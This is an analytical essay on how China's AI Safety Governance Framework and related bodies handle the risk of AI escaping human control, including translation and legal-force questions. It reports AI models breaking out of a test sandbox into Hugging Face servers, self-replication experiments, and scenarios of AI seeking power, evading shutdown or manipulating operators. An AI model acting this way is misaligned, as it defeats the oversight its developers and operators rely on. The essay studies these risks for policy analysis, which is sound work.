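# Loss of control in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and its AI Safety and Development Association

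## Who writes China's AI safety documents and what their key words mean

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a Chinese guidance document that lists the risks of artificial intelligence and pairs them with technical and managerial countermeasures. One of these risks is loss of control, in which people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. A national standards committee known as TC260 has published three editions, in September 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. In February 2025, a network of Chinese universities and research centres launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries.

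To judge how far such a text commits anyone, readers need to know its authors' position in the Chinese state and the legal force of their documents. Two key Chinese words, *anquan* and *shikong*, also lose some of their meaning in English.

### The committee, the regulator and the emergency response centre

TC260 is short for National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity. Such committees bring together interested parties to draft and review technical standards. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has a database entry on TC260 under an older name, *National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee (TC260)*. The entry gives its founding date as 15 April 2002 and lists the Standardization Administration of China as its related body.

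TC260 formally belongs to the standards bureaucracy, but in practice it answers to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. According to Rogier Creemers, who studies modern China at Leiden University, the CAC has direct authority over the committee (Kuo, 2023, *In a League of Its Own*). TC260's chair, Wang Jingtao, is also a deputy director of the CAC, according to a March 2026 meeting agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standards.

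The CAC is a Communist Party organ as much as a state one. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces it to a government office set up in 2011 to clean up websites and manage online news. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, reorganised that office and gave it authority over online content. Since 2018 official lists have placed it under the Party's Central Committee, as a single institution with "two nameplates". The second nameplate is the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi Jinping chairs. The CAC's director in 2022, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy director of the Party's propaganda department. Laws passed in 2016 and 2021 added cybersecurity, data security and personal information to the CAC's original job of policing content, and in 2022 it used these powers to fine the ride-hailing company DiDi US$1.2 billion.

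CNCERT-CC, the national computer emergency response team, detects cyberattacks, coordinates the response to them, and runs a national database of software vulnerabilities. UNIDIR's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China (CNCERT/CC)* dates it to August 2001 and describes it as non-governmental and non-profit. "Non-governmental" is hard to reconcile with Creemers's account, in which the CAC has direct authority over this centre too.

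CNCERT-CC organised the drafting of the 2025 framework under the CAC's guidance, according to the CAC's notice, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The CAC also guided the 2026 edition, but the official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), attributes the work to the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a data and technology centre that belongs to the CAC, and unnamed research institutes and companies. CNCERT-CC does not appear in the notice, which gives no reason for its absence.

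Outside experts also take part. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, found that the acknowledgments in the framework's 2025 edition include Alibaba, Huawei, and leading laboratories and universities. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), they therefore treat the framework as evidence of how China's AI policy community thinks. They are more cautious about using it to infer the Party leadership's priorities, because the 2025 edition covers nearly thirty risks without ranking them by political importance.

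### What force a framework has

Chinese official texts differ a great deal in force, and English-language news reports often flatten the differences. The main types relevant here are these:

| Type of document | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding; outranks regulations and rules |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Binding; ranks below laws |
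| Departmental rule | Ministries and other bodies with legal authority to make rules | Binding within the issuer's field |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | State Council, or a body it authorises | Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails it |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The state standards administration; a committee such as TC260 drafts it | Voluntary in principle |
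| Party document | Organs of the Communist Party | Traditionally binds Party members only |
| TC260 framework | TC260 | Guidance |

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) sets the ranking of the first three. Under its Article 91, a department may not use a rule to add to anyone's obligations unless a law, or a State Council regulation, decision or order, gives it grounds. A technical committee has even less power to add obligations.

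The CAC fits awkwardly into this scheme. It has issued what it calls departmental rules since 2017. In 2022, DigiChina pointed out that the CAC no longer formally belonged to the State Council, whose departments usually make such rules, and asked whether the CAC's provisions were something else. The 2023 text of the Legislation Law also lets "bodies prescribed by law" make rules. That phrase seems wide enough to cover the CAC, since many statutes assign it powers.

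Party documents are outside the ranking, but a Party decision about AI can still determine which laws the state writes, because Article 3 of the Legislation Law puts all legislation under the Party's leadership. DigiChina also observed that the Party increasingly uses its internal regulations in areas it once left to the state.

The legal force of a standard depends on whether it is mandatory. The *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017, SESEC's English version) imposes civil liability, penalties and, in serious cases, criminal liability for breaching mandatory standards, while the state only "encourages" companies to adopt recommended ones. But companies must disclose which standards they follow, and Article 36 also makes a company liable if its product falls short of a standard it has disclosed, so a voluntary standard can become binding on a company that declares it.

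The CAC's 2025 notice calls the framework a technical document of TC260. It is not even a recommended standard, and Sheehan and Singer state that it is not a binding regulatory document. A developer who ignores its advice on loss of control breaks no law unless another text imposes the same duty.

Even so, Chinese companies have reason to read the framework closely. Four months after the first edition, TC260 circulated a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with the comparable framework from its standards agency. Regulators may also rely on voluntary standards. In June 2026, TC260 proposed changes to a recommended standard on personal information.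 Li and Zhou judged in *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection* that the changes would probably shape enforcement despite having no binding force.

Xi Rui and Liu Jingwei (郗 and 柳, 2026) found that China's cybersecurity laws, regulations and departmental rules cite few technical standards, and that most of the citations are to a small number of mandatory ones. Some provisions refer to standards that do not exist. A new risk in the framework is therefore a reasonable sign of what standards drafters may take up next, but weak evidence that any company will have to do something about it.

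### Anquan and shikong

The Chinese title of the framework contains the word *anquan* (安全), which means both "safety" and "security", so a translator has to choose between them. In English, "safety" usually suggests protection from accidents and unintended harm, while "security" suggests protection from attackers or protection of the state.

TC260 titled its own English version of the first edition *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), but the state news agency, Xinhua, reported the launch in English under the headline *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024). The central government put that report on its website. A reader could expect a text about unreliable or runaway machines from the first title and one about hackers and national defence from the second. The document deals with both, and TC260's translation also uses both words, with a heading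 on "safety and security risks".

In international debate, "AI safety" often refers to extreme risks from advanced systems. Sheehan and Singer note that the Chinese term *anquan* covers those risks as well as the cybersecurity of AI models and the control of politically sensitive content. When a Chinese official promises more work on AI *anquan*, the official may mean any of these, and readers can tell which only from the details of the text.

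*Shikong* (失控) translates easily as "loss of control", but its meaning is broad. It joins the characters for "lose" and "control", and in everyday Chinese it can describe a car skidding off the road, a spreading fire or a person who can no longer contain their anger. The word does not imply that the thing out of control has aims of its own. Applied to AI, it means that a system does not run as people intend, or that people can no longer effectively oversee and stop it.

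That definition is broad because the official usage is. In its 2024 English text, TC260 uses "loss of control" for AI systems that fail after improper use or an outside attack, and lists it with interruptions and declining performance. A separate clause describes AI that tries to take control from humans, the scenario that worries researchers most, so a search for "loss of control" alone would miss it.

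### Human control before 2024

The demand that people stay in charge of AI is older than the framework. On 25 September 2021 a state committee, the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, published a code of conduct, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). One of its six basic requirements is "controllability and trustworthiness". People must keep full power to make their own decisions, may refuse an AI service, and may withdraw from it or halt an AI system's operation at any time. The passage ends by requiring that AI be "always under human control".

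The strength of this demand is debatable. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated the text as giving people the right to "terminate" the operation of AI systems. A second translation, listed in a database of AI policy texts as AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has the weaker "suspend", and has "meaningful human control" where the Georgetown version has only "human control". In both versions, the sentence about control follows a list of rights similar to those a customer has against a service provider. The committee asked developers and suppliers to monitor their systems, prevent systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene. It set out no means of enforcement or punishments, and it did not discuss systems that resist being switched off.

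Between 2021 and 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), in some cases with other ministries, issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, on synthetic images, audio and video, and on generative AI services. Creemers attributes the CAC's role to its existing power over online content, which it interpreted as covering content that AI recommends or generates. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI regulation up to 2025, with privacy, discrimination and effects on work as secondary concerns. They did not expect that order of priority to change, even as the 2025 framework gave more space to loss of control. A risk can take up much more of the framework without gaining any legal force.

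Human control meanwhile became a regular theme in Chinese diplomacy. AGORA's summary, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), lists it among the principles that China's ambassador put to the UN Security Council in July 2023. On 18 October 2023, Xi Jinping announced a broader statement of China's position at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

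The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about relations between states. In it, China asks for equal rights to develop AI, respect for national sovereignty and a larger voice for developing countries, and opposes "exclusive groups" and interference with the AI supply chain. Control takes up part of one sentence. Organisations that research and develop AI should "ensure that AI always remains under human control", make it easier to explain and predict, and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The same paragraph recommends testing AI according to its level of risk, but does not define human control or describe how people might lose it.

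Chinese standards officials took up the Initiative within weeks. At a TC260 meeting in the first days of November 2023, Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, proposed using it as a guiding framework for developing standards, SESEC reported. TC260 wrote in the preface to the 2024 framework that one purpose of the document was to implement the Initiative. It also reused the Initiative's language, including the description of AI as "a new area of human development". The official notices of the 2025 and 2026 editions again link the framework to the Initiative.

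Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience, although this background and the official English translations of the first two editions could suggest that it is diplomacy aimed at foreigners. They note that the first edition had already produced domestic standards, and that China released the second at its own cybersecurity week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly met the following week. Their case is persuasive, but a text written for Chinese ministries and developers can still be useful to Chinese diplomats.

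Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in late 2023, around the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. These are government-backed bodies that study the risks of AI or work to reduce them. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that some concentrate on catastrophic risks and others on nearer harms such as bias and privacy violations. China had no equivalent then, and in the Initiative it backed talks on a new international body within the United Nations.

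## The 2024 framework: loss of control as a future ethical risk

TC260 released Framework 1.0 in Guangzhou on 9 September 2024, as Xinhua reported. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) identifies it as the first Chinese AI safety framework to explicitly describe a future loss of control. The scenario is a single sentence, clause 3.2.4(c), and is the last of 26 listed risks.

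### How Framework 1.0 is built

TC260's framework begins with principles and a short explanation of its method. It then lists the risks, technical countermeasures, and ten governance measures for the state, industry and society. The last part gives guidelines for developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government and infrastructure, and the general public. A table at the end matches each risk to countermeasures.

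The risks fall into two classes. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, and application risks come from its use.

| Class | Group | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Models and algorithms | Poor explainability, bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, adversarial attacks |
| Inherent | Data | Illegal collection, harmful or poisoned training data, careless labelling, leaks |
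| Inherent | AI systems | Flaws and backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure, supply chain disruption |
| Application | Cyberspace | Harmful content, deception of users, leaks through improper use, cyberattacks, flaws that spread when developers reuse a model |
| Application | Real world | Failures in traditional sectors, crime, misuse of dual-use technology such as weapons science |
| Application | Cognition | "Information cocoons", cognitive warfare |
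| Application | Ethics | Discrimination and unequal access to AI, disruption of the social order, AI becoming uncontrollable |

The principles do not include human control, which is a little surprising in a document meant to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative. The Initiative's Chinese text, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, says countries should keep improving the safety, reliability, controllability and fairness of AI. TC260 has a similar list of four, but with transparency instead of controllability. This may be only an editing choice, but in 2025 TC260 added a principle on preventing loss of control.

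### The five steps

Clause 3.2.4(c) lists five things AI might do as the technology advances: acquire external resources on its own, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek external power, and try to take control from humans. TC260 defines none of these terms, so readers have to rely on their usual meanings in discussions of AI risk.

**Acquiring external resources** would mean that a system obtains computing power, money, data or access that its operators did not give it. The word "autonomously" matters because an AI agent that rents a server at its user's request also acquires a resource, but without any loss of control. An incident in July 2026 comes much closer to what the clause describes. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Party journal *Qiushi*, recounts a cybersecurity test that barred two OpenAI models from direct internet access. The models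 broke out through a security flaw, reasoned that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold material from the test, and got into its servers.

In **self-replication**, a model copies its own files to another machine and starts a working copy there, so switching off the original would not stop the system. In January 2025, four months after the framework came out, eWeek's *AI Goes Rogue?* (2025) reported that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had shown AI systems replicating themselves without human intervention, in experiments using Meta's Llama-3.1. Copying in a laboratory is far from spreading despite people's efforts to stop it, but researchers could now test at least one step in a scenario about the future.

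**Self-awareness** is the hardest step to interpret. The Chinese term, 自我意识, could refer to conscious experience, for which there is no agreed test, or only to a system's accurate knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. The other four steps do not depend on consciousness, and it is debatable whether consciousness belongs in a definition of loss of control. In Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026), Hu Naying, who works on AI safety governance at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, writes that recent cases of models overstepping their limits in tests do not show that AI has a consciousness of its own. Hu also argues that behaviour that looks like deception does not prove humanlike intent, though it can still do real harm.

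The "power" in **seeking external power** translates 权力, which means authority, not electricity. An AI system might seek it by gaining administrator rights over other systems, or influence over people and institutions.

**Contending for control** would mean trying to take over decisions that people had kept for themselves, or trying to prevent people from correcting or stopping the system. The clause covers such an attempt whether or not it succeeds.

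### What the clause leaves out

TC260 does not explain why an AI system would do any of this. Almost two years later, Zhong offered an explanation using a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In it, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible uses more and more of the world's materials, land and energy to make them. It removes obstacles because they are in its way, not out of malice. Zhong adds that an agent's hundreds or thousands of small operations can lead to a result its designers never imagined, so checking that everything it is told is safe does not guarantee a safe result. On this account, resources and power are useful for almost any goal, which explains four of the five steps without relying on self-awareness.

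The clause also includes no estimate of how likely a loss of control is. Experts disagree so widely that any number would have been hard to defend. Zhong cites the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the probability of a complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks people who expect AI to take over are largely projecting human behaviour onto machines.

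The framework also gives no date for the risk, and "future" in the title could mean next year or next century. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in May 2024, was less vague. It warned that growing capability and autonomy "may soon" greatly amplify AI's impact, with risks that include an "irreversible loss of human control". The framework uses neither "soon" nor "irreversible". The paper's co-authors included prominent Chinese scholars such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who studies governance at Tsinghua University. There is no direct evidence that TC260's drafters used the paper, but by September 2024 the idea already had well-known supporters in China.

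Finally, TC260 does not set a threshold, such as a capability, test result or incident that would show that one of the steps had begun or oblige a developer to stop.

### "There is a risk" or "cannot be ruled out"

TC260 published the clause in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ. The Chinese wording below comes from *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a copy of the document from the consultancy Asia Growth Partners that includes the firm's own English translation.

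| Part of the clause | Chinese | Close translation | TC260's English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 未来脱离控制的风险 | Risk of breaking away from control in the future | "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future" |
| Opening | 不排除 | It cannot be ruled out that AI | "there is a risk of AI" |
| Resources and copying | 自主获取外部资源、自我复制 | autonomously obtains external resources and replicates itself | "autonomously acquiring external resources, conducting self-replication" |
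| Self-awareness | 产生自我意识 | develops self-awareness | "become self-aware" |
| Power | 寻求外部权力 | seeks external power | "seeking for external power" |
| Control | 带来谋求与人类争夺控制权的风险 | bringing a risk that it seeks to contend with humans for control | "attempting to seize control from humans" |

Reuters' translation in The Straits Times, that the scenario "could not be ruled out", is therefore faithful to the Chinese, and Asia Growth Partners translated the opening the same way. Someone who thought the scenario extremely unlikely could accept the Chinese wording. "There is a risk" sounds more like a finding, and English readers will usually take it to mean a danger worth acting on. None of the other 25 risks begins with 不排除. For those, TC260 mostly uses "may" or "will", or describes the problem as one that already exists. TC260 seems to have regarded this risk as the most speculative on its list.

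The difference should not be exaggerated, since the Chinese clause also uses the word "risk", in its title and at its end. At the end, however, the word applies to the contest with humans, and the earlier steps are possibilities that could lead to that contest. The English sentence lists all five steps as equals and drops the causal link. It is therefore more definite than the Chinese that a risk exists, but less clear about how the danger would arise.

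The phrase "there is a risk" appears in the official English text. The Chinese is the better guide to how confident the drafters were, though, because the English has the uneven grammar of a translation.

### An ethical risk of applications

TC260 attributes the risks in its list to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse or malicious use. The scenario in 3.2.4(c) fits neither explanation well. A system could collect resources and resist control without having a defect in the usual sense or anybody misusing it. The scenario concerns what a system itself might do, so it would have fit at least as naturally in the inherent class.

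The clause on loss of control follows two risks that concern gradual changes in society. One is that AI will sort people into groups and treat them unequally, and that the gap in AI between regions will widen. The other is that AI will upset established views of employment, having children and education. This placement makes loss of control look like a long-term social question, although an AI system that copied itself out of a laboratory would require action within hours.

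A more charitable explanation is that TC260 may have been following the habit of Chinese officials, who had treated control as an ethical subject since at least the ethical norms of 2021. The framework does not rank its 26 risks, so last place in the list does not necessarily mean lowest importance.

Some Chinese scholars object to handling AI risk in this way. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, criticises existing research for treating AI safety as an ordinary social risk. Weng argues that this research examines processes and outcomes but neglects the source of the risk and its future effects. Weng proposes planning for an AI equivalent of the Chernobyl accident, with safety thresholds, worst-case scenarios and redundant safeguards. The criticism is aimed at academic research, but it applies equally to clause 3.2.4(c), which contains no safety threshold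 or worst-case scenario.

The classification later changed. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that Framework 1.0 had concentrated on inherent and application risks, and that the 2025 edition paid more attention to derivative risks, including those to employment and ethics.

### Ordinary loss of control in clause 3.2.2(a)

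The clause on runaway AI does not use the word *shikong* (失控). TC260 uses it in 3.2.2(a), in its ordinary sense, for systems that fail after misuse or an attack. That clause covers AI in finance, energy, telecommunications, transport and daily life, and gives self-driving cars and medical diagnosis as examples. It also covers hallucinations and wrong decisions. Such failures can threaten people's safety and property as well as economic and social stability.

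Unlike 3.2.4(c), this clause gives a cause. Engineers already know how to reduce this kind of risk by securing the system, testing it under stress and keeping a backup.

*人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms from the Tsinghua University research centre CISS, treats the two halves of the meaning of *shikong* as separate dimensions. Clause 3.2.2(a) is mostly about systems that do not run as people intend, and 3.2.4(c) is mostly about people who can no longer manage a system. The two overlap, since a car under a hacker's command is also beyond its owner's control. Tsinghua CISS also found no definition of *shikong* as applied to AI in the Chinese literature, so TC260 had no standard usage to follow.

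English translations can hide the distinction. Asia Growth Partners' translation uses "loss of control" both for the failures in 3.2.2(a) and in the title of 3.2.4(c), so a reader could easily think a malfunctioning car and an AI that competes with humans are the same problem at different levels of severity.

### Do the countermeasures answer the scenario?

In the table at the end of the framework, TC260 assigns the scenario one technical countermeasure, 4.2.4(b). It recommends efficient emergency management and control measures for AI systems in key sectors: government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health. These measures could reasonably include a means of shutting a system down. But 4.2.4(b) does not cover a powerful model that a company is still testing, or a general-purpose agent on the open market, unless a key sector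 uses it. TC260 also does not ask that emergency controls work against a system trying to evade them.

The measure would suit the ordinary failures in 3.2.2(a) much better, but TC260 does not list it there. The only technical countermeasure the table gives for those failures is 4.2.2(b), which covers tracing the end use of AI to keep it out of the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction. That would not help with a faulty self-driving car. The mismatch looks like a drafting slip, which is a reason not to read too much into the table's pairings and to search the rest of the document as well.

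The registration proposal in 5.1 looks more promising. TC260 wants AI systems to be registered and to have safety protection from design to maintenance if their "computing and reasoning capacities" reach a certain threshold or if they serve specific industries. A threshold could catch a dangerous model before anyone deploys it. However, TC260 sets no figure, names no registration authority and gives no one the power to refuse or halt a system. It is also unclear what would be measured, because the Chinese 推理能力 can mean the ability to reason or the capacity to run trained models. Asia Growth Partners translates it as "inference capabilities". Wen told CCTV News that regulators can use the framework as a yardstick, but this part gives them no number to measure against.

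Two other governance measures would be relevant to the scenario in 3.2.4(c), but they do not formally apply to it because TC260's table lists both under inherent risks, while the scenario is classified as an application risk. One is the emergency response mechanism in 5.7, which includes incident reporting, contingency plans and drills. The other is the research on explainability in 5.6, meant to help people understand and correct AI decisions. The English version of 5.6 gives its purpose as preventing "malicious consequences" from unintended decisions, but the Chinese has 恶意行为, "malicious behaviour", which is closer to the idea of an AI system that acts against people. Explainability research might reveal such behaviour early.

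The developer guideline most relevant to loss of control is 6.1(d), in which TC260 asks developers to produce "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep value and ethical risks controllable. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and it is the only measure in the document that addresses whether a system would have the goal of taking control. Because the framework lists loss of control as an ethical risk, the guideline can cover it. But the sentence on alignment algorithms is otherwise about bias and the quality of training data, so it may have been meant to address only discrimination.

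Developers should also be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version (6.1(f)) and test models in sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments (6.1(h)). Restoring an old version undoes a bad update but does not recall copies that have already left the developer's machines. The testing guidelines do not include tests for self-replication or attempts to gain power.

Hu's more specific recommendations in Xinhua include network isolation, minimal permissions for agents, independent audits, and the ability to abort a task and withdraw access when something goes wrong. Hu also points out that instructing an agent not to go online is no substitute for cutting the connection. Framework 1.0 has a few related provisions. Service providers should monitor risks in real time, and key-sector users should, in Asia Growth Partners' translation, restrict AI systems' access permissions to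 data. It would be unfair to expect the same detail from TC260 in 2024, because Hu wrote two years later and had actual incidents to learn from.

The clearest demand for human control comes near the end, in 6.3(h), where TC260 tells users in key sectors to supervise AI and make sure it operates "under human authorization" and stays under human control. Under 6.3(i), they should also avoid relying on it completely and be able to switch quickly to human or traditional methods after an accident. The guidelines for developers contain no such demand, although the Global AI Governance Initiative had placed this duty on the organisations that research and develop AI. A hospital that follows the user guidelines can return to manual work when its AI fails, but it cannot stop a copy of the model on somebody else's servers.

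## The 2025 framework: preventing loss of control becomes a principle

TC260 released Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, a year after the first edition. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the drafters wrote in the preface that they had updated the framework because AI had advanced "beyond expectation". They named two advances. The first was reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering and had made AI much more capable. The second was the release of small, efficient models that anyone could download, which allowed many more people to run their own AI systems.

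The document's structure stayed much the same. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies the most important changes as a finer classification of risks and a scheme for grading them. TC260 also rewrote the safety guidelines, which in 2024 addressed developers, providers and users in turn and now follow an AI system from research to everyday use. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty measures in them, and compares the first edition to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. For loss of control, though, the most prominent additions are a principle and an appendix of further principles, which are still closer to declarations than to instructions.

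### Human survival enters the principles

None of the four governance principles in Framework 1.0 was about human control. The 2025 edition adds a fifth, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whose commentary Jiang quotes, says its purpose is to keep the evolution of AI safe, reliable and controllable, and to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and development. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), a summary in China's Science and Technology Daily, uses nearly the same phrase.

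TC260's 2024 clause on runaway AI ended with the struggle for control and did not describe what would happen to people if they lost it. The new principle identifies the stakes as "survival and development", a broad phrase. Chinese officials commonly use "development" to mean economic and social progress, so the phrase could cover an AI failure that set a country back by decades as well as one that killed everyone.

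A regulator adapting the framework for hospitals or banks can skip a listed risk that seems irrelevant to the sector, but the principles apply to the whole document. Loss of control is therefore harder to leave out than it was in 2024, even if the principle is not binding. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the principle but rewords it.

In a commentary on the CAC's official website, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, calls the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance. He says the core objective has shifted from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. This probably overstates the framework's emphasis on control, since the principle is one of five and most of the nearly thirty risks it lists have little to do with runaway AI. But the CAC published the commentary, so it was at least comfortable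 with readers taking the principle that seriously.

The new appendix, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", supports the fifth principle. Sheehan and Singer point out that it puts loss of control first. TC260 asks for a system of human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Jiang reports that the appendix also calls for value alignment. In 2024 TC260 mentioned alignment only in a guideline for developers, mostly in connection with bias and poor training data. In 2025 alignment appears beside human control, which makes it much easier to read as a safeguard against AI with goals of its own.

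### What the "leap" adds to the scenario

TC260 kept the 2024 scenario but added a new first step, in which AI might go through sudden "leaps" in intelligence beyond what people expect. The same steps as before would follow, from acquiring external resources to seeking power, and would create a risk of AI competing with humanity for control. Jiang's translation begins with "it cannot be excluded", so the drafters had not become more certain that any of this would happen. They also kept the causal link between the earlier steps and the contest with humans, a link that the official English version of 2024 had dropped.

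The corresponding 2024 clause began "With the fast development of AI technologies" in TC260's English, which PromptRiskDB's *Ethical Risks (Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future)* reproduces. Fast development can still be steady, and people who follow a steady trend have some time to react, but a leap removes that time. If a model becomes far more capable between one test and the next, its developer may learn of a dangerous ability only when the model already has it.

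In Jiang's English, the drafters use "beyond expectation" both for the previous year's advances and for the leaps that might come. They may have mentioned the possibility of a bigger surprise because AI had just developed faster than they expected, but this is only a guess. In the sentence Jiang quotes, they don't explain what would cause a leap or how a developer could recognise one.

TC260 also moved the scenario. In 2024 it was the last of the application risks, under ethics. Framework 2.0 has a third class, derivative risks, which SESEC describes as the broader effects of large-scale AI adoption on society and the environment. (Geopolitechs attributes three classes to the first edition too, but TC260's 2024 text has only two.) The other risks in the new class include:

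- falling demand for traditional labour, as capital, technology and data become more important to the economy
- the electricity, land and water that computing centres consume, especially when companies build them without coordination
- emotional dependence on AI products that imitate human interaction
- upheaval in established views of employment, childbirth and education

The scenario never fitted well among the application risks, and it fits the new class only slightly better. Job losses and water shortages grow as more people use AI, but a leap could happen in a single developer's data centre before the public had used the model. The framework still lists the scenario among AI's social consequences rather than among the dangers in the technology itself.

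Wang sees the new class more favourably. He argues that it extends the framework beyond familiar subjects such as "harmful content" and "cognitive confrontation" to social structures, scientific activity and the long-term survival of humanity. His description of its range is fair, and it helps explain why such different risks were grouped together, since the main thing they share is that they did not fit well into the older classes.

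### Losing control of weapons knowledge

Jiang reports that elsewhere in Framework 2.0, TC260 also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons and of the ability to make them. TC260 is concerned here that extremists or terrorists could use AI systems to learn how to design, make and use these weapons, which is a different risk from the runaway scenario. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include the basics of such weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents to use in its answer.

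This is a misuse risk, in which control is lost over knowledge rather than over the AI system. The system may do exactly what its user asks, and its operator may be able to switch it off at any moment. The risk therefore fits neither of the two dimensions of *shikong* in CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the Tsinghua glossary.

| | AI competes with humans | Weapons knowledge spreads |
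|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | The AI system's own behaviour | People who misuse the system |
| What people lose | The ability to direct or stop AI | The ability to keep dangerous knowledge from others |
| When | Possibly in the future | Already possible with broadly trained models |
| Main countermeasures | Human final say, circuit breakers, one-click control | Keeping sensitive material out of training data |

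Framework 1.0 already covered the misuse of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. The 2025 framework adds attention to what models learn in training. Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites their analysis as evidence of official recognition. But in the passage Jiang translates, the drafters write that training data "may include" such knowledge, so "inevitably" may be a little stronger than the original.

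TC260 proposes excluding sensitive data about these weapons from training. This could make a model less useful to a terrorist, but it does little about retrieval. A model can still find a text that was not in its training data, in a database or on the internet, and explain it. The framework lists retrieval as part of the danger, so one would expect it to put at least as much emphasis on what a system can look up and which questions it refuses to answer.

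TC260 describes human extremists and terrorists as the users of knowledge about making weapons. The two risks could overlap, since an AI system in conflict with people would be more dangerous if it had this knowledge. But counting every "loss of control" in Framework 2.0 as a warning about runaway AI would overstate how much of the document concerns that risk.

### Human decisions, emergency stops and tests

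The demand that humans have the final say is the broadest of the measures against runaway AI. It is easy to follow in simple cases, such as a hospital where AI proposes a treatment and a doctor decides whether to give it. An AI agent that carries out thousands of small operations is harder to supervise, because nobody can approve them all. TC260 sensibly limits the demand to "critical stages", but somebody then has to identify those stages in advance.

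Even a person who decides at the right stage needs good information. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists two relevant warning signs: manipulating human operators and systematically producing false beliefs, including by leaving out key facts. An operator whose only information comes from the system formally keeps the final say but may still approve the outcome the system is pursuing.

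Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 suggests mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control for "extreme situations". An electrical circuit breaker cuts off a current that becomes dangerously strong, and an AI equivalent would automatically halt a system that crossed some limit, for example if an agent tried to create new accounts or rent servers without permission. One-click control depends on a person noticing the problem and acting. The two complement each other because an automatic limit can react faster than any operator, while an operator may notice problems that the designers didn't anticipate.

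Under the 2025 framework, developers should also test regularly for loss-of-control risk. This fills a gap in the 2024 edition, which had no tests for self-replication or attempts to gain power. Such tests might look for the behaviors on the Institute for Security and Technology's list, which are much easier to observe than self-awareness: attempts to avoid shutdown or correction, concealment of errors, and efforts to obtain restricted access and elevated permissions.

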